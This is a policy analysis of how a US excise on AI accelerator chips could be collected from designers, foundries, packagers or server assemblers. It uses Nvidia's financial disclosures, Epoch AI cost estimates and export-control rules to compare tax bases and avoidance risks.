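The other designers include AMD, which competes with Nvidia in selling accelerators, and Broadcom, which helps cloud companies develop their own. Both earn much less from AI chips than Nvidia does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres, and Huawei leads a group of Chinese designers that sell mainly in China. Even with start-ups included, the tax authority would probably deal with only a few dozen companies.

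The IRS could also keep a complete list of taxable products. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, publishes data on just over 180 accelerators. A designer knows a chip's speed and memory before the foundry makes the first wafer and already has to compare them with the limits in US export controls. Registering each model with the IRS would therefore take little extra work.

An auditor could check much of Nvidia's revenue by visiting a few of its customers. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $78 billion together. Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended in July 2026 named no customers but said that three accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the year (Nvidia, 2026). The IRS is also familiar with Nvidia's accounts because it is examining the company's income tax for fiscal 2023 and 2024.

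### The tax compared with the value of the chip

Collecting from designers also allows a much lower tax rate than collecting further upstream, because most of an accelerator's price is added after the foundry and packager have been paid. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

Each B200 contains two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer costs $17,000 and that most likely 60% of its dies work. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of this size, so 39 would work, at a cost of $436 each or about $870 a pair. The B200 also has 192 gigabytes of memory, which costs $2,880 at Epoch AI's central price of $15 per gigabyte. The remaining $2,650 or so covers packaging, power components, assembly, and the dies and memory lost when a packaged module fails its tests.

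A 10% tax on a $35,000 chip would be $3,500. The table shows the rate needed to raise the same $3,500 at other points.

| What the government taxes | Estimated value | Rate needed to raise $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Two working dies | $870 | 402% |
| Memory | $2,880 | 122% |
| Finished module, at production cost | $6,400 | 55% |
| Finished module, at the designer's price | $35,000 | 10% |

The tax rate on the dies depends heavily on the share of them that work, which foundries keep secret. Across Epoch AI's range of 40% to 70% for that share, the rate would be between about 270% and 470%. The rate on the designer's price would vary less, from 8.8% for a $40,000 chip to 11.7% for a $30,000 one.

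At these rates, hiding $100 of the price of dies from the invoice would save $402 in tax, compared with $10 for hiding $100 of the price of a B200.

Nvidia began production shipments of Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026, so the B200 figures are already becoming dated. In newer Epoch AI estimates, which cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips up to the end of 2025, memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%. More expensive memory would bring production cost closer to the selling price. For example, if the B200's memory doubled in price, the module would cost $9,280 to make and the tax would equal 38% of production cost instead of 55%, while the value of the dies would not change.

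The four companies' components cost about $52 billion in 2025, by the same estimates. Nvidia's data centre computing revenue over almost the same period was more than three times that, even though the $52 billion includes its competitors' chips.

The gap between cost and price looks smaller in Nvidia's accounts than in the B200 figures. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a gross margin of 74.8%, so Nvidia spent about 25 cents on making its products for each dollar of sales. A tax of 10% of the price would equal about 40% of production cost. Epoch AI thinks boards and larger systems, which bring in most of Nvidia's Blackwell revenue, probably have lower margins than single chips. On either estimate, a tax on production cost would need a rate at least about four times as high as a tax on Nvidia's price to raise the same revenue.

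### Can the government rely on audited accounts?

On 4 December 2026, Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it would miss the deadline for its latest quarterly report. According to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026), the company had found weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting and blamed senior managers for failing to set "an appropriate tone at the top".

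Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its records accurate. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026) reports that investors should no longer rely on Nvidia's earlier assessments of its controls, or on the related opinion of its auditor, PwC. Nvidia said it knew of no misstatement in its past accounts, and it had not announced any correction to them. The SEC is also looking into Nvidia's accounting, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges.

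Nvidia has disclosed that its internal records list about $13.3 billion of transactions in 2024 and 2025 connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over possible export violations. EconoTimes reports that the records did not show whether the parties had completed every transaction. A 10% excise on all of them would have come to about $1.33 billion, but an auditor would first have had to establish which chips Nvidia had actually sold.

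Nvidia's troubles weaken the argument that the government can trust a large company's accounts. They are a weaker objection to collecting the tax from only a few companies, because the government can inspect a few closely. The IRS could ask a designer for the same kind of monthly figures on production, stock and shipments that TTB gets from cigarette makers, then check them against the foundry's and packager's invoices and customers' purchase records.

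The physical part of that check would be harder for accelerators than for cigarettes. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, up from $21.4 billion in January, but contractors do its manufacturing, mostly in Asia. American inspectors could demand Nvidia's records in California, but they would need permission to count the chips in a Taiwanese factory.

### Where does the sale take place?

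Suppose Nvidia's Singapore business sells AI chips to a Taiwanese server maker, which installs them in servers in Mexico and ships the servers to Texas. An excise limited to sales by American companies, or to sales in the United States, might not cover those chips.

Sales like this may be a large part of Nvidia's business. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Nvidia's Singapore business had $104 billion of external revenue in 2025, up 72% in a year. That equals almost half of Nvidia's total revenue for fiscal 2026. The figure is far higher than Nvidia's own figures for customers billed in Singapore, so it appears to cover the Singapore business's sales to customers anywhere.

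The tax a country could claim on a designer's sales depends heavily on whether it uses the billing address or the delivery address. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren note that customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, or about $23.6 billion. Less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped there. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. With a 10% tax, Singapore would have claimed about $2.4 billion by billing address, but less than $0.3 billion by delivery address.

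In late 2025, Nvidia began classifying its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address, and Singapore disappeared from its table of revenue by country. EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's original filing for the quarter that ended in July 2025 put the share of revenue from outside the United States at 50%. Nvidia now gives 30% for the same quarter. The new method reclassified more than $9 billion of revenue from foreign to American without changing where any chips were shipped.

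The reason for the change is disputed. In their letter dated 2 December 2026, the senators ask whether sales in Singapore influenced the decision, and whether Nvidia's tax filings should have shown that it was earning some of this revenue elsewhere, including in China. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, quotes an audit expert who called the timing "curious".

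Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing the next day that the new method was meant to show investors where the chips ultimately went. According to EconoTimes, John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, replied that a customer's headquarters can't show that. Stark accepted that accounting rules allow companies to classify revenue by headquarters. Nvidia warns in its filings that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere other than the headquarters, which supports Stark's objection.

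Customers' headquarters would be an unreliable guide for an excise. Customers based outside the United States provided about 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and 38% in the second. Revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12 billion to $27 billion between the two quarters. This was probably because more chips went through Taiwanese server makers on their way to customers elsewhere, since the location of the world's AI data centres can't have changed that quickly.

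Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. That estimate could not support a tax return. If all of the $42.3 billion of products that Taiwanese customers bought were for data centres, about $32 billion would have gone to the two regions. Because the estimate doesn't separate them, a 10% American tax on the American share could have been anything from almost nothing to $3.2 billion.

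Congress could make the parent company liable for sales by every company it controls, wherever the seller is located. The law would have to say so explicitly, because the existing manufacturers' excises treat each company in a group as a separate taxpayer. The IRS could use some existing filings, since large multinationals already report their revenue and profits by country and file a return for each foreign company they control. However, these filings report amounts of money rather than numbers of chips.

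Establishing where each chip ends up is harder. The law could tax every accelerator the group sells anywhere, then refund the designer for each chip it proves went into a foreign data centre. The designer, rather than the government, would then lose money when evidence was missing. But the refunds would be large. If a hypothetical 30% of the chips behind Nvidia's fiscal 2026 computing revenue went abroad, Nvidia would pay $16.2 billion and reclaim $4.9 billion.

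Without refunds, an American designer would pay the tax on a chip for a German data centre while a foreign competitor would not. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a court might not regard the chip as an American export if it went from Taiwan to Germany without entering the United States.

The senators' requests may show whether a designer could keep the necessary records. Wyden and Warren asked for a breakdown of the chips billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025 by product and final country, and set a deadline of 14 December. At the hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked for a full account of chips sold or shipped to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries in the region, and Huang agreed to provide it, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). A designer that could produce such an account every quarter could also justify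 its refunds.

A designer's knowledge of where its chips are probably becomes less reliable after it sells them. Nvidia already has to follow export controls that depend on where its chips go, yet it is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan to see whether they complied with US rules. A server maker can also resell a machine without telling the designer.

### Moving the price to untaxed products

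A designer that sells complete systems can reduce an ad valorem tax without giving customers a discount. For example, the invoice for a hypothetical $3.36 million rack might list 72 accelerators at $35,000 each, or $2.52 million, and $840,000 for networking, software, cooling and other parts. A 10% tax on the accelerators would be $252,000.

The designer could cut the listed price of each accelerator to $25,000 and add $720,000 to the other items. The rack would still cost $3.36 million before tax, but the tax would fall to $180,000. The buyer would have no reason to object, especially if it shared the $72,000 saving.

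Nvidia sells many other products to which it could shift the price of its chips. Its data centre networking revenue was $31.4 billion in fiscal 2026, or 16% of its data centre revenue, up from 11% a year earlier. That share rose without a chip excise, which shows that the balance between products changes for commercial reasons. Such changes would make deliberate shifting harder to spot.

Nvidia's main sales table used to divide data centre revenue into computing and networking. Since early fiscal 2027, it has divided that revenue by type of customer instead, with large cloud companies on one line and other buyers on another. The IRS could still demand the old split from Nvidia, but investors and journalists would find it harder to notice a sudden shift between computing and networking.

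The designer and its customer could also settle part of the price outside the sale. In 2026, Nvidia began agreeing to buy cloud services from some of the cloud companies that buy its equipment. These commitments, which typically last six years, totalled $36 billion in July. Nvidia can owe less if the cloud companies find other customers. Nvidia had also invested $99 billion in shares of companies in its industry.

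These deals have commercial purposes, and there is no evidence that Nvidia uses them to disguise its prices. But under a 10% excise, a designer could take $1,000 off each chip and recover the money by paying the customer less for cloud services. This would cut the tax by $100 per chip. An auditor who looked only at the chip invoice would see an ordinary discount. The existing rule on "special arrangements" between seller and buyer could let the IRS substitute a fair price, but an auditor would first have to notice that the two contracts were linked.

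One remedy is to ignore the invoice and divide the price of the rack according to what its parts sell for separately. In the example, the accelerators are worth 75% of the total, so the tax would apply to 75% of $3.36 million, or $2.52 million, however the designer wrote the bill. American accounting rules already require companies to divide the price of a bundle in much the same way. The method needs evidence from separate sales, which may be scarce for the newest accelerators if designers sell them mainly on boards and in racks.

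Taxing the whole rack would avoid dividing its price, and the rate could fall from 10% to 7.5% and still raise $252,000. But the government would have to decide where a rack ends, since one networking system can connect hundreds of racks, and customers could still reduce the tax by buying the other parts separately.

A specific tax solves the problem more thoroughly. At $3,500 per accelerator, the tax on the rack would be $252,000 regardless of the invoice or any side agreements, and the IRS would only have to check the number of accelerators.

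A flat charge per module also has a weakness, because designers decide how much computing each module contains. The B200 already has two large dies. If a later product had four, customers could buy the same amount of computing in half as many modules and pay half the tax. The charge would also fall harder on cheaper chips, taking 17.5% of the price of a $20,000 accelerator but 10% of a $35,000 one.

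A tax that rose with performance would reduce both distortions. The tax on a module with twice the computing power would be twice as high, so combining two modules into one would save nothing. Designers already calculate total processing performance for export controls, and an independent laboratory could test a sample of each model. To keep the tax near 10% of the price, Congress would have to lower the rate regularly, because each generation of chips offers more computing per dollar.

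When a company designs an accelerator for its own data centres and never sells it, the law usually taxes a constructive price at first use. If the law set that price at cost plus 20%, a cloud company that could make a chip like the B200 for $6,400 would owe $768 under a 10% tax, compared with $3,500 on an equivalent chip from Nvidia. This difference would encourage large buyers to design their own chips. A specific or performance-based tax would treat both chips alike and would not need a constructive price. When a company such as Broadcom supplies the finished chip, there is an invoice, but the customer may own much of the design, so the law would have to say which company owes the tax.

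### Foreign designers and companies that move

An American tax on designers would work well only while most leading designers were American. If a foreign designer with no staff or assets in the United States sold accelerators to a server maker in Mexico, the IRS would have little power to collect from it. With a tax of $3,500 per chip, the foreign company could undercut Nvidia by up to 10% without being any more efficient. The law would have to require someone else, most obviously the importer, to pay the tax on those chips.

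Other countries would face this problem from the start. A French excise collected only from French designers would raise almost nothing, although French data centres use many accelerators. France could require Nvidia to register as a taxpayer before selling to French customers, much as European governments require foreign sellers of digital services to register for value-added tax. This works best with large companies that want to keep selling in the country.

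Designers can also move their legal homes more easily than manufacturers can. A designer can transfer its design rights to a foreign subsidiary by contract, whereas a foundry would have to abandon a factory. At the end of fiscal 2026, Nvidia owned $10.4 billion of property and equipment, less than 5% of its annual revenue, and about half of that property and equipment was outside the United States.

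Companies already have tax reasons to earn profits abroad, and Nvidia attributes part of its low income tax rate to countries with lower rates. An excise could give companies a stronger reason. Nvidia's operating profit was about 66% of revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, or roughly $23,000 on a $35,000 chip. Earning that profit in a country with an income tax rate five percentage points lower would save about $1,160, compared with $3,500 from avoiding the excise.

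If the American parent were liable for its whole group's tax, moving only the selling company abroad would bring no benefit. The parent could still try to become foreign. Since 2004, US tax law has treated a foreign company that takes over an American one as American if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80% of the foreign company after the takeover. This blocks the simplest version of the plan, but the rule would not cover a genuine sale to foreign owners or a new designer founded abroad.

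A designer that moved abroad would still depend on the American market. Customers with headquarters in the United States provided 69% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and many of its engineers work there. If the tax applied to every accelerator installed in an American data centre, whoever designed or sold it, Nvidia could not avoid it by moving. Congress could still collect the tax mainly from designers, but it would need a second remitter for chips whose designers it could not compel to pay.

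## Could foundries or chip packagers collect it?

Factories are harder to move than a designer's legal home, which can change by contract, and few factories can make or package advanced chips. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making them, according to Epoch AI, and virtually all high-end AI accelerators use its packaging technology. A tax authority that could count the modules leaving the packaging plants would miss few accelerators outside China. But most of those plants are in Taiwan. Foundries handle the chips one step earlier and often can't tell which of their wafers will become AI chips.

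### What a foundry can see

A foundry knows how many wafers it makes, which manufacturing process it uses and what it charges, but not what the finished accelerator will sell for. A wafer yields enough working dies for about 19.5 Nvidia B200s, so with a $3,500 tax on each chip, the foundry would owe about $68,000 on a wafer that it sells for about $17,000.

The same kind of wafer could hold phone chips. TSMC's first factory in Arizona is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer held 500 phone processors, a flat tax of $68,000 per wafer would add $136 to the cost of each processor. The law would therefore have to exempt wafers for phones and ordinary computers, and the foundry would have to know which wafers those were.

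The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of powerful AI chips and expects foundries to check what they are making. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why they often can't. A customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway. A customer could also order a die just below the limit that arouses suspicion, then pay a separate packager to build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits. A tax on powerful dies would encourage customers to do the same.

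A tax of $68,000 per wafer would come to about $3,000 per B200 if 70% of the dies worked, but about $5,200 if only 40% did. The tax per chip would be highest for new designs, because their early wafers usually have more faults.

### AI's share of each component

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies (processors, as opposed to memory) in 2025. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value.

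No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI estimates supply and demand separately. TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of manufacturing process but not the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At Epoch AI's central estimate of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC had 90% of the market, the world made about 445,000. Epoch AI adds the 5-nanometre generation and shifts the period back by some weeks, because a foundry finishes a wafer well before anyone sells the accelerator. It estimates that 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers were available for chips produced in 2025.

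On the demand side, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each designer sold, largely from revenue, and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then works out what those chips required. A million B200s, for example, contain two million dies. At 39 working dies per wafer, they would need about 51,000 wafers, or 1.5% of the supply.

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity either, so Epoch AI assumes linear growth between analysts' estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Its memory estimate starts from statements by Micron, one of the three makers, that the world market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

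Errors in any of these inputs could move the results by several percentage points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives slightly different figures. It estimates that the four designers took roughly 80% to 85% of CoWoS supply after TSMC expanded it during 2025, and about 11% of advanced logic. The estimates leave out other designers, so some of the remaining CoWoS capacity also goes into AI chips.

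Even on the lower figures, a packager would rarely have to decide whether a customer's product was exempt, while a foundry would have to decide this for nearly nine wafers in ten. Of about 3.35 million advanced wafers, roughly 2.95 million went to phones, computers and other uses. If 2% of the wafers claimed as exempt actually held AI dies, about 59,000 would escape the tax, equal to about 15% of the 400,000 wafers the four designers used. The same 2% error in packaging would involve at most about 2,400 of roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers.

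AI's share of advanced wafers will probably rise. Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to the 3-nanometre process, which high-end phone and computer processors also use. Even if the share doubled to 24%, a foundry tax would still have to exempt about three-quarters of the wafers.

### What a packager could count

A packager, unlike a foundry, handles the whole taxable product, so it can count units. But its bill is not a useful price to tax, because it depends on whether the packager or the designer buys the memory.

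Suppose a packager charges $1,000 to package a B200, an invented figure. Raising $3,500 would take a 350% tax on that fee. If the packager also bought the $2,880 of memory and billed for it, the fee would rise to $3,880 and the tax to $13,580 for the same chip. Designers would therefore all buy their own memory. A fixed charge avoids this because it doesn't depend on who buys what.

The law could base a fixed charge on the number of modules, on the area of the processor dies inside them, or on the amount of memory. In the table, each charge is set so that the tax on a B200 is $3,500, then applied to two other Nvidia chips, the older H200 and the newer B300.

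| Basis of the tax | Rate | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | $3,500 each | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Processor die area | $2.19 per square millimetre | $1,750 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Memory | $18.23 per gigabyte | $2,570 | $3,500 | $5,250 |

The H200 has one large processor die where the others have two, so a tax on die area would remove the incentive to combine dies in fewer modules. But each newer process fits more computing power into a square millimetre, so the tax per unit of computing would fall with each generation. The memory charge would rise instead, because designers have been adding memory faster than dies. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than the B200.

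If designers registered their chip models with the tax authority, a packager could report only model numbers and quantities. It wouldn't have to measure performance, which it may be no better at than a foundry. An inspector could check the registration by taking a few modules from the line and comparing their die area and memory with the declared design.

The packager is better suited to counting modules than to paying the tax. In the example, it would have to send the government $3,500 for a job that earned it $1,000, then recover the money from the designer. If a start-up ordered 10,000 modules and went bankrupt before paying, the packager could lose $35 million in tax on work worth $10 million. Packagers would probably demand the tax in advance from small customers. The IRS resolved a similar mismatch at fuel terminals by collecting the tax from the fuel's owner and having the terminal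 operator supply the records.

A tax collected at the packaging plant would also be due before the chips are sold. According to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 that it probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval. A tax of $3,500 per chip on that stock would have been about $2.45 billion. Duty suspension would solve this by letting registered designers store untaxed modules, but the tax authority would then have to inspect their warehouses as well as the packaging plants.

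Some powerful chips don't use advanced packaging. The RTX 4090, a gaming card caught by US export controls, uses conventional packaging and ordinary graphics memory. A tax on advanced packaging would miss it, which may suit a legislature that doesn't want to tax gamers. But a high enough tax would give data centres a reason to buy such cards in bulk.

### Taxing the memory instead

Memory makers could collect the tax instead of packagers. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory on a large scale outside China, and AI chips use almost all of it. A tax on each gigabyte would be easy to calculate, need few exemptions and cover any accelerator that uses the memory, whoever designed or packaged it.

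Its weakness is that designers can economise on memory. At Epoch AI's central price of $15 a gigabyte, a charge of $18.23 would more than double the cost of memory. A designer could respond by fitting less of it or relying on other kinds. Cerebras, an American company, already makes very large AI processors that keep their working data in memory built into the processor. The tax could therefore change how companies design chips without reducing the amount of computing they sell.

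Buyers could also stockpile memory before the tax began. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, as the United States was cutting off such sales. The US government could limit stockpiling by also taxing memory that companies already held when the tax took effect, provided the memory was within its jurisdiction.

Most high-bandwidth memory would be made or packaged outside the United States. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Korea could tax their output more easily than the United States could. SK Hynix is building a memory-packaging plant in Indiana but has delayed mass production there from the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029, according to Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026). Micron is American, but its new packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory, due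 to start production in early 2027, is in Singapore.

### An export rule that already uses these firms as checkpoints

The export rule of January 2025 shows how a government can make foundries and packagers check chips on its behalf. A foundry or packager that ships any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or below must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. This presumption covers modern phone processors as well as accelerators. The company needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption.

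The rule originally gave it three ways to do so. The simplest depends on who designed the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a first list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Boeing. Other designers could count as "authorised" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, had no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agreed to supply information about themselves and their chips.

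The other two routes depend on the finished product. In one, the foundry packages the chip itself outside the embargoed countries. According to the law firm WSGR, it must then attest, among other things, that the packaged chip has either fewer than 30 billion transistors or no high-bandwidth memory. In the other, the foundry relies on an attestation from one of 24 approved packagers, which include TSMC, Amkor and Intel.

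An earlier warning sign applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but officials lowered the threshold after finding that chips below that count could still exceed the performance limits. They settled on measures that companies can verify. A foundry knows which process it used, and the foundry and packager can work out the transistor count together. A tax could use the same approach, although transistor count alone would be a poor definition of an AI chip, because Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in Nvidia's B200.

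Foundries must also file quarterly reports on the restricted chips they make for authorised designers, giving product names, model numbers where known, and quantities. The bureau gave foundries this duty because they are few and deal with a much larger number of designers and packagers, which is also the usual argument for collecting a tax upstream.

The reports would nevertheless be of little use to a tax authority, because they do not cover approved designers. The companies that would owe most of a chip tax, including Nvidia, are on the approved list. Export officials want to find unfamiliar customers who may be lying and can largely ignore the well-known ones, but tax officials would mainly need information about the well-known ones. Extending the reports to approved designers would require little new administration, since foundries already know how many wafers they make for Nvidia.

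A tax would share practical problems that industry raised in comments on the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies and has an interest in lighter rules, objected that a packager had to attest to a chip's contents before receiving the wafer, let alone finishing the product. It also asked whether to count "dummy" transistors, which do no calculations but help the factory produce an even surface. It wanted exemptions for test chips and for wafers on which several customers share space to try out designs. The association argued that only the company doing the packaging can validate the transistor count, which supports measuring chips at packaging.

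The due diligence rule is still in force, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports, although the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls issued a day earlier. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval if they wanted to keep their authorised status, which then lasts 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. A tax authority that had to approve designers one by one could face similar delays.

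The government tightened the rule in November 2026, with effect from the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence to receive advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the change affects foundries and packagers that handle chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

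### What Taiwan could tax and what the United States could compel

Taiwan could tax accelerators more easily than any other government, because the packaging lines are on its territory. Even wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona generally go there for advanced packaging. Taiwanese inspectors could visit the packaging lines, count the modules and seize goods if a company failed to pay. Taiwan already charges a commodity tax on goods such as cars and petrol, which manufacturers owe when the goods leave the factory.

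But that tax exempts exports, as excises usually do, and most accelerators packaged in Taiwan eventually go abroad. To raise much money, Taiwan would have to tax its exports. A tax of $1,000 per module would then raise $1 billion for every million modules. Taiwan would keep all the revenue, while designers and data centres, mostly American, would bear much of the cost.

Taiwan has strong reasons not to try this. Designers would move packaging elsewhere as capacity became available, and the United States would probably retaliate. In January 2026 the two sides announced a trade and investment deal that includes $250 billion of Taiwanese companies' direct investment in the United States. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the deal with prompting TSMC to raise its planned American investment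 to $265 billion. A new tax on Nvidia's chips would put such arrangements at risk.

Taiwan could instead collect a tax for the country where each chip ends up and send the money there. The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, but they signed the trade deal through unofficial representative offices and could perhaps do the same for a tax. Packagers would struggle to tell which country was owed the money, though, because they return the module to the designer or send it to a board maker and may never learn which data centre buys it.

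The United States has considerable power over foreign chip factories, but it is mostly the power to withhold things. Its export controls cover goods made abroad with American technology, including equipment used in every advanced foundry. In June 2026, for example, the government fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software produced in Germany for Huawei, because its plants used equipment derived from American technology. The export rule's demands on Taiwanese foundries rest on the same kind of authority.

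American rules can even determine the route a chip takes. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allows certain chips to go to China only after independent testing in the United States. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) also requires the exporter to certify that American customers will not face delays as a result. Since the government can require chips to pass through an American laboratory, it can evidently require that they be counted too.

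Getting a foreign packager to pay the tax is harder. Congress would have to pass a law making a Taiwanese company liable for work it did in Taiwan. TSMC would find such a law hard to ignore because the IRS could seize its assets in Arizona, but a packager without American assets could refuse to pay. The strongest threat under export controls is to cut a factory off from American equipment and software. That threat is believable for stopping sales to the Chinese military, but much less so for collecting an unpaid tax, because carrying it out would close a factory that also makes Nvidia's chips.

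The United States would also have to decide which chips to tax. If it taxed every module that TSMC packaged, it would be taxing a Taiwanese company on chips that might go straight to Japan or Germany, and those countries could object or copy the tax. If it taxed only chips bound for America, the packager would again need to know each chip's destination. The government could avoid both problems by asking TSMC only for information, such as the serial number of every finished accelerator and the designer that ordered it, and collecting the tax from another company.

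### When packaging comes to America

The United States could directly tax packaging done on its soil, but little will be done there for several years. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. An executive said in April that the company aimed to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC has not announced which chips the plant will handle. It currently plans two packaging facilities and six logic factories in Arizona, and intends to add more of both.

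Amkor, an American packaging company, may start sooner. Its first Arizona plant is due to begin production in 2028, according to Voltgrid News. Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026) reports that customers have already committed to more than the plant can handle, so Amkor plans a second phase that would nearly triple its cleanroom space and bring the investment to about $12 billion. Construction of that phase should run from late 2027 to the end of 2029.

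TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor under the agreement, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026). A designer might then deal only with TSMC while Amkor completed its chips. That would further complicate a tax on the packaging fee, because Amkor could charge TSMC one price and TSMC could charge the designer another. It would not affect a count of modules leaving Amkor's building.

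Taiwan will remain important even after these plants open. TSMC is developing a large packaging site in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, whose infrastructure should be complete by 2031, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. About 30% of TSMC's wafer capacity at 2 nanometres and below should be in Arizona once the announced factories are finished, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Most of the rest would presumably be in Taiwan.

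A US tax collected only from US plants would work against the policy of bringing chip production home. Designers would choose Taiwan over Arizona if packaging a module in Arizona added $3,500 of tax. Imported accelerators would need to be subject to an equal charge from the day the tax began, and that charge would bring in nearly all the revenue for the first few years.

Packaging is also spreading beyond TSMC. TSMC has not been able to meet demand for CoWoS since 2023, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that customers have turned to other packagers, including Amkor and Taiwan's SPIL, and to other methods, such as Intel's EMIB. EMIB connects neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate, whereas CoWoS typically places all the dies on one larger layer of silicon wiring. Intel can do this work in the United States.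 TrendForce expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027, when TSMC plans to have expanded its CoWoS capacity by more than 60%.

A few more packagers would add little to the cost of administering the tax, since there would still be far fewer packagers than server makers or data centres. The greater danger is defining the taxed chips by how they are packaged. If Congress taxed chips packaged with CoWoS, designers could avoid the tax by switching to EMIB. A definition based on the product would last longer, such as any package that joins a processor die to high-bandwidth memory, by whatever method. Congress would still have to revise it if designers found a way to do without that memory.

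## Could server assemblers collect it?

Server assemblers are the last manufacturers to handle an accelerator before a data centre switches it on. They know how many accelerators each server contains and where it is going, which packagers often don't know. But an assembler may earn less on a server than the tax on the chips inside it, and some assemblers build with chips their customers own.

### Who builds the servers

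Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn build servers to order and sell many of them directly to cloud companies. Brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts direct sales by contract manufacturers at 53.9% of the world market. Dell had 13.4%, Supermicro 6.1%, Lenovo 5.1% and Hewlett Packard Enterprise 3.5%.

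These shares include ordinary servers, but those with accelerators accounted for $114.9 billion of the total. Sellers other than the five largest brands and the contract manufacturers had 15.6% of the market, or about $26 billion in three months. A tax authority could probably collect most of the tax from a dozen or so companies, but it would have to find the rest among many smaller ones.

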